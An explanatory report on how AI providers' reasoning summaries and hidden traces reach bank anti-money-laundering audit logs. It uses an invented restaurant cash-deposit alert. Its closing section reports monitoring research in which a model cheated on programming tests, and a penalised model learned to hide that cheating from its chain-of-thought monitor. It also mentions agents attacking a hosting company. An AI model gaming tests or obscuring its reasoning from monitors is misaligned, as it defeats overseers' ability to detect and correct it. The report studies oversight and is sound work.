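# Reasoning summaries from AI providers in bank audit logs

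## How an AI agent's reasoning enters a bank's records

Banks have to monitor their customers' accounts for signs of money laundering and for dealings with people or companies under sanctions. Software does most of this monitoring and creates an alert for review when a transaction or customer fits a suspicious pattern. Analysts used to decide whether to close or escalate each alert, a decision called the disposition. Some banks now give part of this work to AI agents, programs in which a language model looks up records and then recommends or makes the disposition.

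Many such agents can run on a reasoning model, a language model that generates working text before it answers. The main commercial providers do not share the complete working text, called the full trace, raw reasoning trace or chain of thought. Instead, a bank may receive a reasoning summary, a shorter text written by a separate process called the summarizer, which is often a second model. It may also receive an encrypted reasoning block, a string that only the provider can read and that the bank sends back so that the model can continue its work in a later call. Or it may receive an empty field. The bank can store whatever it receives in the audit log, the record that later reviewers use to reconstruct how the bank handled the alert. These reviewers include the examiner, an official of a supervisory authority who inspects the bank's compliance programme.

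Public accounts of these agents come largely from the banks and vendors themselves. *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime* (Crosman, 2026) reports that FNBO, a bank in Omaha, credits its agents with halving the time it takes to research alerts. FIS (2026), a supplier of core banking software, announced in October that any US bank could now buy its agent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models. *Starling Bank deploys AI agent for AML alerts* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the British bank's agent investigates an alert, produces the audit trail and issues a decision within 17 seconds. Starling has not disclosed whose model the agent uses or how far people review its decisions.

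The agent appeals to banks because it could save analysts time. FIS cites industry estimates that 90 to 95 per cent of alerts are false alarms and that analysts spend 40 to 60 per cent of their investigation time assembling data. Its own headline figure, a cut of more than 90 per cent in first-level review time at Amalgamated Bank in New York, deserves more caution because, as The Paypers' *FIS AML agent built with Anthropic reaches US banks* (2026) points out, it is a projection and not a result from live use.

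### A restaurant's cash deposits

In a fictitious case, a restaurant makes six cash deposits into its bank account in ten days, each on a different business day. The deposits range from 9,100 to 9,800 dollars. The monitoring system raises an alert, and an AI agent closes it, attributing the deposits to seasonal trade.

The amounts matter because a US bank must file a currency transaction report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, for cash transactions above 10,000 dollars. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* explains that a bank must add up the cash it knows one person has deposited across all its domestic branches in a business day and treat the total as a single transaction. (FFIEC is the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, which publishes the manual US bank examiners use; BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act.)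 Any two of the restaurant's deposits would therefore have triggered a report if made on the same day, but because they were spread over six days, more than 55,000 dollars entered the account without the bank filing one.

Arranging cash transactions to evade the report is an offence called structuring, which eCFR's *§ 1010.314 Structured transactions* sets out in the current federal rules. The offence is defined by the customer's purpose, regardless of where the money came from or whether any single day's total exceeds 10,000 dollars. This makes structuring hard to identify from a bank statement, and FFIEC's *Appendix G* warns examiners and banks against trying. If a customer deposits 9,900 dollars in cash on Monday and again on Wednesday, the bank should not assume structuring, but it may need to look into the nature of the transactions, the account's history and whatever else it knows about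 the customer.

The threshold could change. It was 10,000 dollars in September 2026, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026). That month, Hill (2026) reported in *Bessent Teases Higher AML Reporting Thresholds For Banks* that the Treasury Secretary had told Congress the administration was moving toward looser reporting requirements. Roland (2026) had reported in July, in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, that a pending rule proposal left the figure unchanged. A higher threshold would change only the amounts in the example, since customers can structure transactions around any threshold.

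The amounts alone therefore can't show why a restaurant made six deposits just under the reporting threshold. It might well take in nine thousand dollars between trips to the bank in its busy months, or it might be keeping its deposits small on purpose. FIS advertises its product with nearly the same example, claiming that the agent can distinguish a seasonal spike in cash from deposits deliberately kept just under the threshold and explain the difference to the analyst. The decision depends on how a person or an AI agent weighed the surrounding facts, so the record of that reasoning matters more here than it would for an alert that a single lookup can resolve.

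### From the lookups to the examiner

An agent works through an alert in rounds. *AMLBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that trace illicit funds across blockchains, gives a compact description of the loop, and it carries over to a bank's alerts without much change. The history of the case starts with the task alone, H₀ = [x]. In round t the model produces a decision

aₜ = π(g, D, Hₜ₋₁)

where g is the written guidance for the investigation, D describes the lookups available to the model, Hₜ₋₁ is everything in the history so far, and π is the language model treated as a function. The decision contains either one or more lookups or a final submission. If it contains lookups, the software runs them and adds the results to the history, and the next round begins. The investigation ends when the model requests nothing further and produces a valid result.

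In the restaurant example, x is the alert. The lookups fetch the six deposits with their dates and branches, the customer's file, and the account's earlier history. The final submission is the disposition.

The formula leaves out the working text. A reasoning model generates some of this text before a decision, so the full trace of one alert can contain several passages with database results between them. In the restaurant's full trace, one passage mentions that the customer made two of the six deposits at a branch 200 miles away. The model sets this fact aside in the same passage and then closes the alert. The reasoning summary omits the distant branch.

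A human investigator would want to know who carried the cash 200 miles and why, because the answer helps distinguish a busy season from a customer avoiding attention. The distance alone proves nothing, since the owner may have family or a second kitchen there.

The human reviewer, where there is one, sees the entry next. Every output of the FIS agent is a recommendation, and no case closes until an analyst confirms it. An analyst who opens the restaurant's entry finds a disposition, a short closing note and the summary, none of which gives her a reason to ask about branches. If the bank keeps the lookup results, she could still find the branch codes there in plain form, because the bank's own systems supplied the deposit records. But she cannot learn that the model had the fact in its working text and discounted it. This matters because the bank needs a better lookup if the agent never retrieved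 the branch, whereas if the agent retrieved it and discounted it, the bank has reason to doubt every other cash alert the agent has closed.

The examiner arrives later, perhaps long after anyone remembers the case. FFIEC divides a bank's system for monitoring suspicious activity into five parts: identifying unusual activity, managing alerts, deciding whether to file a suspicious activity report, completing and filing it, and monitoring continuing activity. The restaurant's alert does not lead to a filing. Under FFIEC's procedures, examiners check whether a bank has a process for documenting decisions not to file, although KPMG's *FinCEN FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reporting* relays official guidance that the law does not require banks to document them.

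Vendors write with examiners in mind. When FIS first announced the agent in May 2026, it promised that every decision would be traceable and auditable. According to its October release, the audit trail holds each recommendation, "the reasoning behind it" and the analyst's final decision. FIS does not specify in the release whether that reasoning is a full trace, a provider's summary or a rationale the model wrote for the file, and an examiner could mistake any of these for another.

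### Why working text looks like an explanation

OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a developer guide focused on the 2025 models o3 and o4-mini, illustrates the mechanism with two small examples. In the first, o4-mini was asked for a joke and produced 148 tokens (words or pieces of words), of which 128 were reasoning that the user never saw and the rest were the reply. In the second, the model is asked about the weather in Paris, generates some reasoning, and requests a weather lookup using the city's coordinates. The developer's program runs the lookup and sends the result back with the earlier reasoning, and the model answers.

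OpenAI advises developers to send the reasoning back to the model because it improves results, by about 3 per cent on a benchmark of software problems. The gain is modest, but it gives some support to reading the full trace as the model's reasons. The text affects what the model does next, whereas a commentary added afterwards would be of little use to the next step.

The form of the text encourages the same reading. Like an analyst's memo, it uses ordinary sentences to work through considerations, dropping some along the way, before reaching a conclusion. In the restaurant's case, the trace covers the amounts, the branches and then the season before ending in closure, so a reader naturally supposes that the alert closed because of the season. That may be true, but the model might have closed the alert whatever the passage about branches contained, or something missing from the text, such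 as the customer's low risk rating, might have decided the outcome.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish between whether a reasoning trace is visible, whether it is faithful, and whether it can be used to detect faults. They argue that visibility establishes only that someone has disclosed the trace. Their strict standard for faithfulness requires that the model's internal activations encode what a reasoning step states and that this encoding causally contribute to the output. Whether the text can be used to detect a particular fault depends on the person or monitoring program reading it. They cite a survey by Fazl Barez and colleagues, which found that roughly a quarter of papers on chain-of-thought treated the written reasoning as evidence that a model was interpretable, with higher rates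 in high-stakes fields such as medicine. If researchers make this mistake, bank analysts with a queue of alerts can hardly be expected to avoid it.

### Four levels of observation

Li and colleagues also rank what an observer might have access to by its distance from the model's computation. The closest is the computation itself, meaning the activations inside the network and the causal pathways through them. In the restaurant's case, this is where the 200 miles either affected the outcome or didn't. Observing it requires access to the model's internals and research methods that no compliance department uses on its alerts.

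A bank can read the full reasoning trace if it runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters the developer has published) on its own machines, but generally not if it uses a commercial provider. Providers have a commercial motive to withhold full traces because they make it easier to train another model on the outputs, a practice called distillation.

The third level is the processed trace, a version the provider has summarized, filtered or compressed. Reasoning summaries belong to this level. The last level is the user-facing explanation shown in an interface or a report, such as the note "closed, seasonal trade" in the restaurant's file.

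Each step down can lose information that a reviewer needs or add something that was not there before. Li and colleagues argue that a provider's summary of a full trace may omit the hedging, backtracking and self-correction that a reader would use to judge how firm the conclusion was. The summary may also look more coherent than the trace or contain claims that the trace does not support. A user-facing explanation may then depart further from the trace in order to be clear, comply with policy or persuade. The restaurant's summary shows the plainest kind of loss, because it leaves out a doubt that the model raised and dismissed before attributing the cash deposits to seasonal trade. The paper's experiments cover only internal computation and full traces, so they do not test these claims about summaries and user-facing explanations.

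One detail of the ranking doesn't quite fit a bank's agent, because the closing note doesn't have to pass through the summarizer. The model can write the note as part of its final answer, directly after the full trace, so a bank may hold two texts derived separately from the same trace. If the note and the summary agree, that is only weak evidence that either is accurate, because both could repeat the trace's errors or leave out the same awkward fact.

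A reasoning summary is therefore two steps removed from the computation. The trace can misrepresent the computation, and the summary can misrepresent the trace, independently of each other. Suppose the summarizer had summarized the trace perfectly, including the distant branch. If the customer's risk rating had in fact decided the matter and the trace never mentioned it, the bank would have an accurate summary of a misleading trace. Even if the trace was faithful, the existing summary would still omit the one consideration that a reviewer would have wanted to challenge.

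A bank might file the summary and treat it as the record of the agent's reasoning. It might insist on the full trace, if necessary by running an open-weight model. Or it might put no weight on reasoning text of any kind and rely on the evidence, which is close to the approach of *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), where each disposition comes with a compact set of citations that a reviewer can check. The choice between these views depends on three questions:

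- How accurately and completely does a reasoning summary report the full trace? This is summary fidelity, and if it is high, a bank loses little by keeping the summary alone.
- How accurately does the full trace report what actually determined the model's answer? This is faithfulness, and if it is low, a bank that fights for the full trace may gain less than it expects.
- Do bank examiners require the full trace, and would an examiner with the restaurant's file open recognise that the text under "reasoning" was only a summary of it?

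## What providers return and what the bank's log contains

A bank's software reaches a commercial model through an API, which accepts a structured request and returns a response made up of named fields. Everything the bank can log about the model's reasoning arrives in these fields as readable text, an encrypted string or a token count. Providers often revise the fields, and a request that filled one of them on an older model may leave it empty on a newer one.

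### The readable text

Anthropic's *Thinking*, the reference page on reasoning in the company's Claude models, described the format as of 25 November 2026. A response is a series of blocks, with thinking blocks before the answer. Each thinking block has a `thinking` field for readable text and a `signature` field containing an encrypted copy of the full trace. The readable text is a summary. The `display` setting controls whether it appears, but no value returns the full trace in readable form.

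The field contains the summary when the value is `summarized` and is empty when the value is `omitted`. With `updates`, which is still in beta testing, it is empty except for short progress notes. The default is `omitted` on Anthropic's recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and `summarized` on Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and older models. If a bank relies on the default and moves its agent from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 by changing only the model's name in the request, the log will contain reasoning text up to the switch and blanks afterward, provided the request uses a thinking mode that both models accept. No error will appear, because an empty field is a valid response.

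Anthropic recommends `omitted` for applications that do not show reasoning to their users, because the answer starts arriving sooner. An agent that clears alerts overnight looks like such an application to the engineer who builds it, even though people read its log.

OpenAI does not return the raw reasoning either. According to its documentation of 22 November 2026, the response includes a summary only if the customer requests one with the `summary` parameter, and for the latest models the customer may first have to verify its organisation. According to Google's *Gemini thinking* of 23 September 2026, the customer likewise receives only the final output by default, and the `thinking_summaries` setting adds a summary. A bank that keeps the default settings therefore gets no readable reasoning from the newest models of any of these three providers.

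Anthropic also discloses that the summary is written by a different model from the one the customer requested. The model that did the reasoning never receives the summary, so the summary, unlike the full trace, is not used in the agent's next round. Anthropic states that the summary preserves the key ideas but gives no measurement of how well it does so.

The summarizer can change while the model stays the same. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also sells access to Claude. Its *Extended thinking* (2026), a draft page dated 5 January for the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, warned that the summarizer's prompt could change. OpenAI offers concise and detailed summarizers, depending on the model, and an `auto` setting that selects the most detailed one available. It notes that finer settings may be added. Two entries in a bank's log could therefore mention different things because the provider changed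 the summarizer between them, and the bank could not tell this from the text.

Unusually, the same AWS page mentions a way to request the full trace. According to the page, customers who wanted the full text from Claude 4 models should contact their account team, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet still returned it by default. It is unclear whether the offer extends to the models Anthropic has released since.

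A reader could easily mistake a summary in a log for the reasoning itself, because the style does not distinguish them. OpenAI's documentation includes the summary for a request about the capital of France, which is written in the first person and briefly considers adding "just a hint of that charm" before arriving at a plain answer. Google Cloud's *Thinking*, as of 26 August 2026, gives a much longer example about a quadratic equation, which includes the line "My gut tells me to try factoring" and several rounds of checking.

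Google Cloud tells customers that they can view "the full thinking process" in Agent Studio, its console for building prompts, but further down the same page it describes the contents of the console's Thoughts panel as summarized. An analyst who read only the first statement and pasted the panel's contents into a case file would mislabel a summary as the full thinking process.

A bank that wants more than the summary might tell the agent to write its reasoning into the answer. Anthropic warns that several recent models, including Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, may refuse requests to reproduce their internal reasoning in the response text, with the refusal category `reasoning_extraction`. An instruction to copy all working into the case note could therefore produce a refusal where the bank expected a disposition. Asking for a short justification of the decision seems less likely to cause a refusal,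 but the justification is new text that the model writes for the file.

### Progress notes in the reasoning field

Some recent Claude models also write progress updates between lookups. Anthropic describes these as notes for the person watching the agent, about what the model has just found and will do next. In the restaurant's case, one might read, "Retrieved six cash deposits. Checking last year's takings next." Each note arrives as a separate thinking block directly before the lookup it introduces, and Anthropic returns a summary of the note instead of the original.

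Anthropic states that a progress note cannot be distinguished from a block of summarized reasoning when `display` is set to `summarized`. The note's position does not identify it either, because a reasoning block can also come just before a lookup. Under `updates`, any thinking block that contains text is a progress note, so the bank can identify the notes with certainty but loses the reasoning summaries. No value of `display` returns both kinds of text with separate labels.

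Anyone who measures how much reasoning a log contains by counting non-empty thinking blocks would also count status lines. They could also count a fixed sentence, "This part of the response was interrupted before it finished", which Anthropic inserts when a response hits a limit soon after a lookup.

OpenAI separates the two more clearly. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 return interim remarks as ordinary messages, outside the reasoning item. A `phase` field labels these remarks `commentary` and the completed answer `final_answer`. The bank's log preserves this distinction only if the bank stores that field.

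### How the encrypted reasoning block works

When the bank's software sends the restaurant's deposit records to the model, it includes the encrypted block unchanged. The provider decrypts the block and restores the original working text to the model's input, and the model continues from there with the deposit records.

Anthropic's servers rebuild the trace from the signature. If the readable field was empty when the customer received the block, the servers ignore any text the customer adds to it before sending the block back. The text an analyst can read is therefore separate from the text the agent works from, even though both are in the same block.

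OpenAI can instead hold the reasoning on its own servers, and the bank continues the case by sending the previous response's identifier. If the bank switches storage off, or has an agreement that OpenAI will retain none of its data, each reasoning item includes an `encrypted_content` property by default. Google offers a similar choice in its Interactions API, where every reasoning step carries a signature. But in generateContent, another Google interface, Gemini 2.5 models return signatures only when the request offers the model functions to call, and Gemini 3 models "may" return them with any part of the response, according to Google's documentation of 6 September 2026.

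Providers check a reasoning block before they use it. OpenAI removes earlier reasoning when the customer switches to another model family or a less capable model, or reuses the block from another organisation. It also leaves out reasoning from earlier turns if the model's settings exclude it. From GPT-6.2 onward, it also removes the reasoning if the end user's identifier changes or the customer edits anything that came before the reasoning.

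A bank could accidentally trigger the rule on edits. Before the next round begins, its software might replace the restaurant owner's name in an earlier lookup result with a code, to limit the personal data the bank sends out. GPT-6.2 would then finish the case without the reasoning that followed that result. OpenAI reports the removal and its cause in the `input_transformations` field, but if the bank's log does not store this field, the case will look ordinary.

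Anthropic treats the same edit more strictly. On its newest models, changing the instructions, the available tools or an earlier message can make the whole request fail, which an engineer is likely to notice. Some losses produce no error. For example, Opus 5.5 cannot read blocks from Fable 5.1, so switching from Fable to Opus in the middle of a case drops the earlier reasoning.

Anthropic may also return a `redacted_thinking` block when it withholds part of the reasoning for safety reasons. This block contains encrypted data and no readable text under any setting. Software that collects only `thinking` blocks discards it, so the log contains no record that the model generated that part of the reasoning.

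The main differences between the interfaces are these:

| Interface and date of documentation | Readable reasoning by default | Setting that adds a summary | Encrypted block | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, recent Claude models, November 2026 | None | `display: "summarized"` | In every thinking block | Part of the output count |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier, November 2026 | Summary | On already | In every thinking block | Part of the output count |
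| OpenAI, Responses API, November 2026 | None | `summary: "auto"` | By default when OpenAI does not store the response | Separate count |
| Google, Interactions API, September 2026 | None | `thinking_summaries: "auto"` | In every thought step | Separate count |
| Google, generateContent, September 2026 | None | `includeThoughts: true` | Depends on model and request | Separate count |

### What the token count tells an auditor

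All three providers charge for the full trace, whatever the customer gets to read. If the trace has T tokens, the summary S and the answer A, then

billed output = T + A

visible text = S + A

and the difference between them is T − S. When the summary is missing, the difference is the whole trace. The arithmetic is approximate, since OpenAI also counts some formatting tokens that the customer never sees. Google's documentation contains a sample response that reports 171 tokens of output and 297 tokens of thought, so a customer with summaries off would pay for 468 tokens and see 171.

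The count is useful to an auditor mainly as evidence that reasoning took place. Claude models can skip thinking on a simple request, and the response then has no thinking block. An empty block means that the model reasoned but the bank did not receive the text. If the log preserves this difference, an auditor can separate alerts the agent closed without reasoning from those it closed after reasoning that the bank cannot see.

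Token counts can also help reviewers decide which files to pull. If the agent usually uses 3,000 tokens on a cash alert but used 400 on the restaurant's, that is a reason to check the file. If a 3,000-token trace comes with an 80-token summary, the summary must leave out most of what the model wrote.

The number does not show what the trace contains, though. A long trace might discuss the restaurant's address at length and never mention the distant branch, while a short one might include a careful assessment of the branch. The bank also cannot check the count, because only the provider can read the text behind it.

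Comparisons between alerts also require care. OpenAI's pro mode counts the tokens from all the model work behind an answer, so its totals will be higher than standard mode's for similar cases. On newer OpenAI models, a bank can raise or lower the reasoning effort partway through a case, but the response still reports the effort set in the original request. An auditor who grouped alerts by that field could put a lightly examined case among the thoroughly examined ones.

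### How often a requested summary is missing

A provider may return no summary even when summaries are switched on. Google says a thought step can contain only a signature, for example when a request is simple and the model did not reason enough to generate a summary. Two studies of OpenAI models give an idea of how often summaries are missing.

Between July and September 2026, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis asked GPT-5.5 to suggest 20 references for each of 1,000 scientific papers, once at low and once at high reasoning effort, and requested a reasoning summary every time (*Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, 2026). The model returned references but no summary for 138 of the low-effort calls (13.8 per cent) and 101 of the high-effort calls (10.1 per cent).

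They scored each summary for signs of caution and checking, and gave missing summaries the lowest score. They acknowledge that the scores therefore do not distinguish a missing summary from one that mentions no checking. A bank reviewer who treats a blank as evidence that the agent did not consider the branch would make the same error, with more serious consequences.

Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, had GPT-5.4 forecast rulings of the European Court of Human Rights from the facts of each case. The reasoning summary was empty in 50 per cent of cases when the prompt gave no method, 20 per cent when it gave a legal expert's step-by-step method, and 7 per cent when it gave a method that the model itself had drawn from the court's official guide. These percentages would fit 15, 6 and 2 of the 30 cases in the dataset, so the differences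 are based on few cases.

Raina and colleagues used OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many providers. OpenRouter or the request settings may have caused some of the blanks. OpenAI returns a summary only on request, and many summaries did arrive, so a failure to request them cannot explain all the blanks.

In both studies, blank summaries were less common when the model was set to reason more or did reason more. In the legal study, average reasoning rose from 1,709 tokens with the first prompt to 2,016 with the second and 3,550 with the third, partly because the third ran at a higher effort setting. This pattern only partly fits Google's explanation, because 1,709 tokens is hardly too little to summarize. If the pattern holds for bank alerts, the cases an agent closes most quickly are the most likely to lack a summary, including the routine closures that nobody looks at again.

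Alert review also takes several calls to the model, and each can come back blank. If a proportion p of summaries is missing and the blanks fall independently, the chance of at least one gap over n calls is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At the rates that Mobini and colleagues found, between 41 and 52 per cent of five-call investigations would have at least one gap. This is only an illustration, because blanks probably cluster and recalling references without lookups is a different task from investigating an account. It does suggest that a low rate of blanks per call can leave a large share of case files incomplete.

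### Software between the bank and the provider

Responses often pass through other software, such as a gateway that gives a bank one interface to many providers' models, before they reach the log. LiteLLM is one such gateway, and its documentation, *'Thinking' / 'Reasoning Content'* (as of 3 December 2026), shows how a gateway can affect the record.

LiteLLM puts the readable reasoning from every provider in a single field called `reasoning_content`. For Claude and OpenAI models, that text is a summary. For an open-weight model that the bank hosts itself, it can be the full trace. LiteLLM also supports xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek, but its description of the field does not specify which kind of text each supplies. An auditor who finds `reasoning_content` in a log therefore needs to know the model, the settings and the date to tell which kind of text it contains.

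Gateways can also lose reasoning. OpenAI's older Chat Completions format has no equivalent of Claude's thinking blocks, and according to LiteLLM, several programs built for that format ignore the blocks and don't send them back after a lookup. In Anthropic's older manual thinking mode, this makes the next request fail. LiteLLM recommends turning thinking off for that turn so that the conversation can continue. A bank's agent could therefore reason about the alert, receive the deposit records and then decide without further reasoning. The log would show a normal disposition but no thinking block at the step where the branch codes arrived.

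Another LiteLLM feature replaces the requested reasoning effort with one that the chosen model accepts. A request for medium effort may be sent as high or low, depending on the configuration. LiteLLM records each change in its own log only if the administrator has turned on the necessary level of detail. If the bank's audit log copies the original request, it will contain the requested effort instead of the one sent to the model.

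Any tool that records responses at the bank's end can store only what the provider sent, which also limits what vendors can promise about audit trails. Because FIS's agent runs on Claude, the reasoning in its advertised audit trail could be a full trace only if FIS uses a very old model or has a special arrangement of the kind AWS mentioned. A bank that buys the agent would have to inspect the stored fields to find out what the trail holds. Starling has not named its model, so the possibilities can't be narrowed even this far in its case.

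### One alert, three records

What the log contains for the restaurant's alert depends heavily on the configuration. The first two records below come from a recent Claude model, once with default settings and once with the summary switched on. The third comes from an open-weight model on the bank's own machines. For simplicity, suppose that the full trace and the disposition in the final call were the same in all three cases. The wording and the numbers are invented.

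| Stored item | Default settings | Summary switched on | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup results | Six deposits with dates, amounts and branch codes; customer file; account history | The same | The same |
| Reasoning text | Empty | "Reviewing six cash deposits between $9,100 and $9,800. Cash takings also rose at this time last year. The pattern is consistent with seasonal trade, so I'm closing the alert." | "... All six are just under 10,000, so structuring is possible. Two were made at a branch 200 miles away. Odd, but the owner may have been travelling. I'll set that aside. Takings rose at this time last year too, so seasonal trade explains the amounts. Close ..." |
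| Encrypted reasoning block | Long unreadable string | Long unreadable string | None |
| Closing note | "Closed, seasonal trade" | "Closed, seasonal trade" | "Closed, seasonal trade" |
| Output tokens | 1,240 | 1,240 | 1,240 |

With default settings, the analyst has the evidence and the decision but cannot read the reasoning that connects them. She can tell from the empty block and the token count that the model generated more than a thousand tokens of reasoning. OpenAI would instead return a reasoning item without a summary, and if it stored the response, the bank would have an identifier in place of the encrypted string.

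The second record is more likely to mislead her because it reads like a complete account, with the amounts, a comparison with the previous year and a conclusion. The token count is the only sign of how much is missing, and an analyst with a queue of alerts has little reason to compare 1,240 tokens with a three-sentence paragraph.

The third record shows her that the model identified the distant branch but discounted it based on a guess about the owner's travels. She can reopen the alert and ask who made those deposits. She can also search the agent's other closed cases for similar guesses, which she could not do with the first two records.

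The comparison is too favorable to the open-weight option in one respect. A bank that replaced Claude with an open-weight model would get that model's decision as well as its trace, and either could be worse. The bank would also have to save the model's text at every step, because an agent's full trace is spread over several calls. If it saves only the last response for each alert, it loses whatever the model wrote before the earlier lookups, even if that text was readable at the time.

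## Why providers withhold the full trace

Commercial providers could return the full trace in readable form, as Anthropic did with one model in 2025. They give three reasons for withholding it: full traces help competitors copy a model, traces can contain harmful or private material, and a trace that customers read may become less useful for catching misbehaviour. They developed these arguments mainly with competitors and chat users in mind, so a bank has to work out what each implies for an audit log.

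### From hidden reasoning to an empty field

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024 and hid the full trace from the start. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) lists user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the trace among the factors the company weighed. OpenAI chose to show users a model-written summary instead, and acknowledged that this decision had disadvantages.

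Anthropic made the opposite choice with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. The model returned its reasoning, and Anthropic encrypted only the passages that its safety systems flagged. Anthropic argued that people who can watch the model reason find its answers easier to understand and check. It also said its researchers had used contradictions between a model's reasoning and its answers to look for deception.

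The visible trace was a research preview. *Budget for Reasoning to the Token*, a news summary of the release, lists three drawbacks that Anthropic named: the text lacked Claude's usual personality, might not reflect the model's actual reasoning, and could reveal flaws for malicious users to exploit.

In May 2025, Anthropic also began providing summaries in place of the full trace, with Claude 4. It said the purpose was "preventing misuse" but did not specify what kind. At launch, the company said only about 5 per cent of traces needed summarizing, because most were short enough to show in full. By November 2026, it was telling customers that the readable text is "never the raw chain of thought".

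Google also moved its Gemini models to thought summaries in 2025. In 2026 Anthropic made the empty field the default on its new models.

### Distillation

Of the three providers, OpenAI makes the commercial argument most directly. In 2024 it listed competitive advantage among its reasons, and it now describes removing earlier reasoning from some requests as one of its "safeguards against distillation". Anthropic's phrase "preventing misuse" may cover the same concern. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) accept that other developers could train models on published traces, citing a post by Anthropic on distillation attacks.

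To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, collects its responses, and trains a second model, the student, to predict that text one token at a time. For a question x and a collected text y₁ … yₙ, training adjusts the student's parameters θ to reduce

loss = − Σ log p_θ(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

If the copier collects only "Closed, seasonal trade" for the restaurant's alert, the student model learns that cases like this one are closed. The full trace provides more than a thousand tokens that show how to compare the amounts, the branches and last year's takings. The copier therefore gets much more training data from the same number of questions.

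Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, agree that full traces are highly vulnerable to copying, but object that summaries deprive users of valuable intermediate information. They propose a compromise called PART, which removes the model's self-talk from the trace and reorders the intermediate conclusions. A person can still follow the rearranged text, but a student model trained on it learns less. In their experiments, PART consistently disrupted distillation across student models of different sizes and types.

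If that result holds beyond the reasoning benchmarks tested, a provider could return far more than a summary without giving away most of the training value. In the restaurant example, a reformulated trace should still include the branch 200 miles away, but it might lose the word "odd" or the order in which the model considered the facts. A reviewer would want both when judging how seriously the model took the distance.

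The risk of distillation is a strong reason not to send full traces to every customer, but a weaker reason to withhold them from a bank that is bound by a contract and supervised by a regulator. When Claude 4 came out, Anthropic told customers who needed the full text "in rare cases" to contact its sales team. A provider could reply that a bank's archive would hold years of traces on servers the provider doesn't control, where a thief could collect them in bulk. Access terms and storage rules might reduce that risk but would not remove it.

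The distillation argument also counts against the summary as evidence. A provider worried about distillation has a reason to leave out the worked steps that would help someone copy its model, and a bank's reviewer needs many of those steps.

### Harmful and private material

OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it did not want to show users an "unaligned" trace directly, meaning one it had not trained to follow its content rules. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, a March 2025 paper by OpenAI researchers Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, gives the example of a user who asks for help making a dangerous chemical. The model may write out information about the substance in its trace before it decides to refuse. The answer would be safe, but anyone who could read the trace would have the information.

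OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells companies that run gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open-weight models, not to show the trace to end users. It warns that a trace could reveal the instructions a company has given the model. It recommends showing a summary instead, as OpenAI does in its own products, where a summarizer "reviews and blocks harmful content".

Much of this argument does not apply when the reader is a bank. The gpt-oss guide distinguishes between end users and the company running the model, which receives the full trace for analysis and safety research. OpenAI also extended its response format for these models so that a single reasoning item can hold both the summary and the full trace. In the restaurant's case, the end user is arguably the restaurant owner. The analyst works for the bank, any instructions in the trace are the bank's own, and she would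 learn nothing new from a description of how people structure cash deposits.

Providers have a fair reason to withhold the full trace, because they serve chat services and banks through the same interface and cannot assume that what they return will stay inside a compliance department. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic encrypted only flagged passages and returned the rest, but this depended on safety systems catching every dangerous passage.

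When a summarizer also blocks harmful content, its summary may omit part of what the trace contains. Suppose the restaurant's trace explained how a customer might spread cash across distant branches to avoid a report. A content filter could wrongly flag that passage as advice on evading the law and drop it from the summary. This is a guess about how a filter might treat banking material, but a bank that receives only the summary cannot rule it out.

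### Pressure on the trace

OpenAI's third argument concerns safety monitoring. In 2024 it argued that a monitor can check a trace for signs that the model is, for example, manipulating a user, if the trace is legible and faithful. This works only if the company does not train the trace to comply with its policies or please readers. Once customers can read the trace, the company has a reason to train it in these ways. The model may then learn to leave incriminating words out of its reasoning while behaving as before.

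Baker and colleagues tested two parts of this argument. During a training run for one of OpenAI's most advanced models, the model found two ways to cheat on programming tasks. It could exit before all the tests had run, or raise an exception that skipped them. The researchers used GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, as a monitor. Given only the model's actions and outputs, the monitor caught 60 per cent of the cheats. Given the full trace as well, it caught 95 per cent, with a similar rate of false alarms.

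They then trained a less advanced model and lowered its reward whenever the monitor found signs of cheating in its trace. With light training, the model produced more honest solutions. With more training, it still cheated, though less often than a model trained without the penalty. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cases. In one example, an unpenalised model writes that it will skip all the tests and then does so, while a penalised model discusses the code at length, as if looking for the bug, and then empties out the test it was supposed to pass.

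In the restaurant's case, the equivalent would be a trace that carefully discusses the deposits and the season but omits the distant branch, which the model had identified and discounted. A bank could learn less from reading that entire trace than from reading the blunt one.

This is the providers' best argument, because it explains why showing the trace could harm even the people who want to read it. Baker and colleagues suggest giving users summaries from a separate model instead, so that nobody has to restrict the trace itself. OpenAI has also offered a practical case for monitoring. Davies and Bearman report that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI said its trace monitoring would probably have caught the activity if it had been running.

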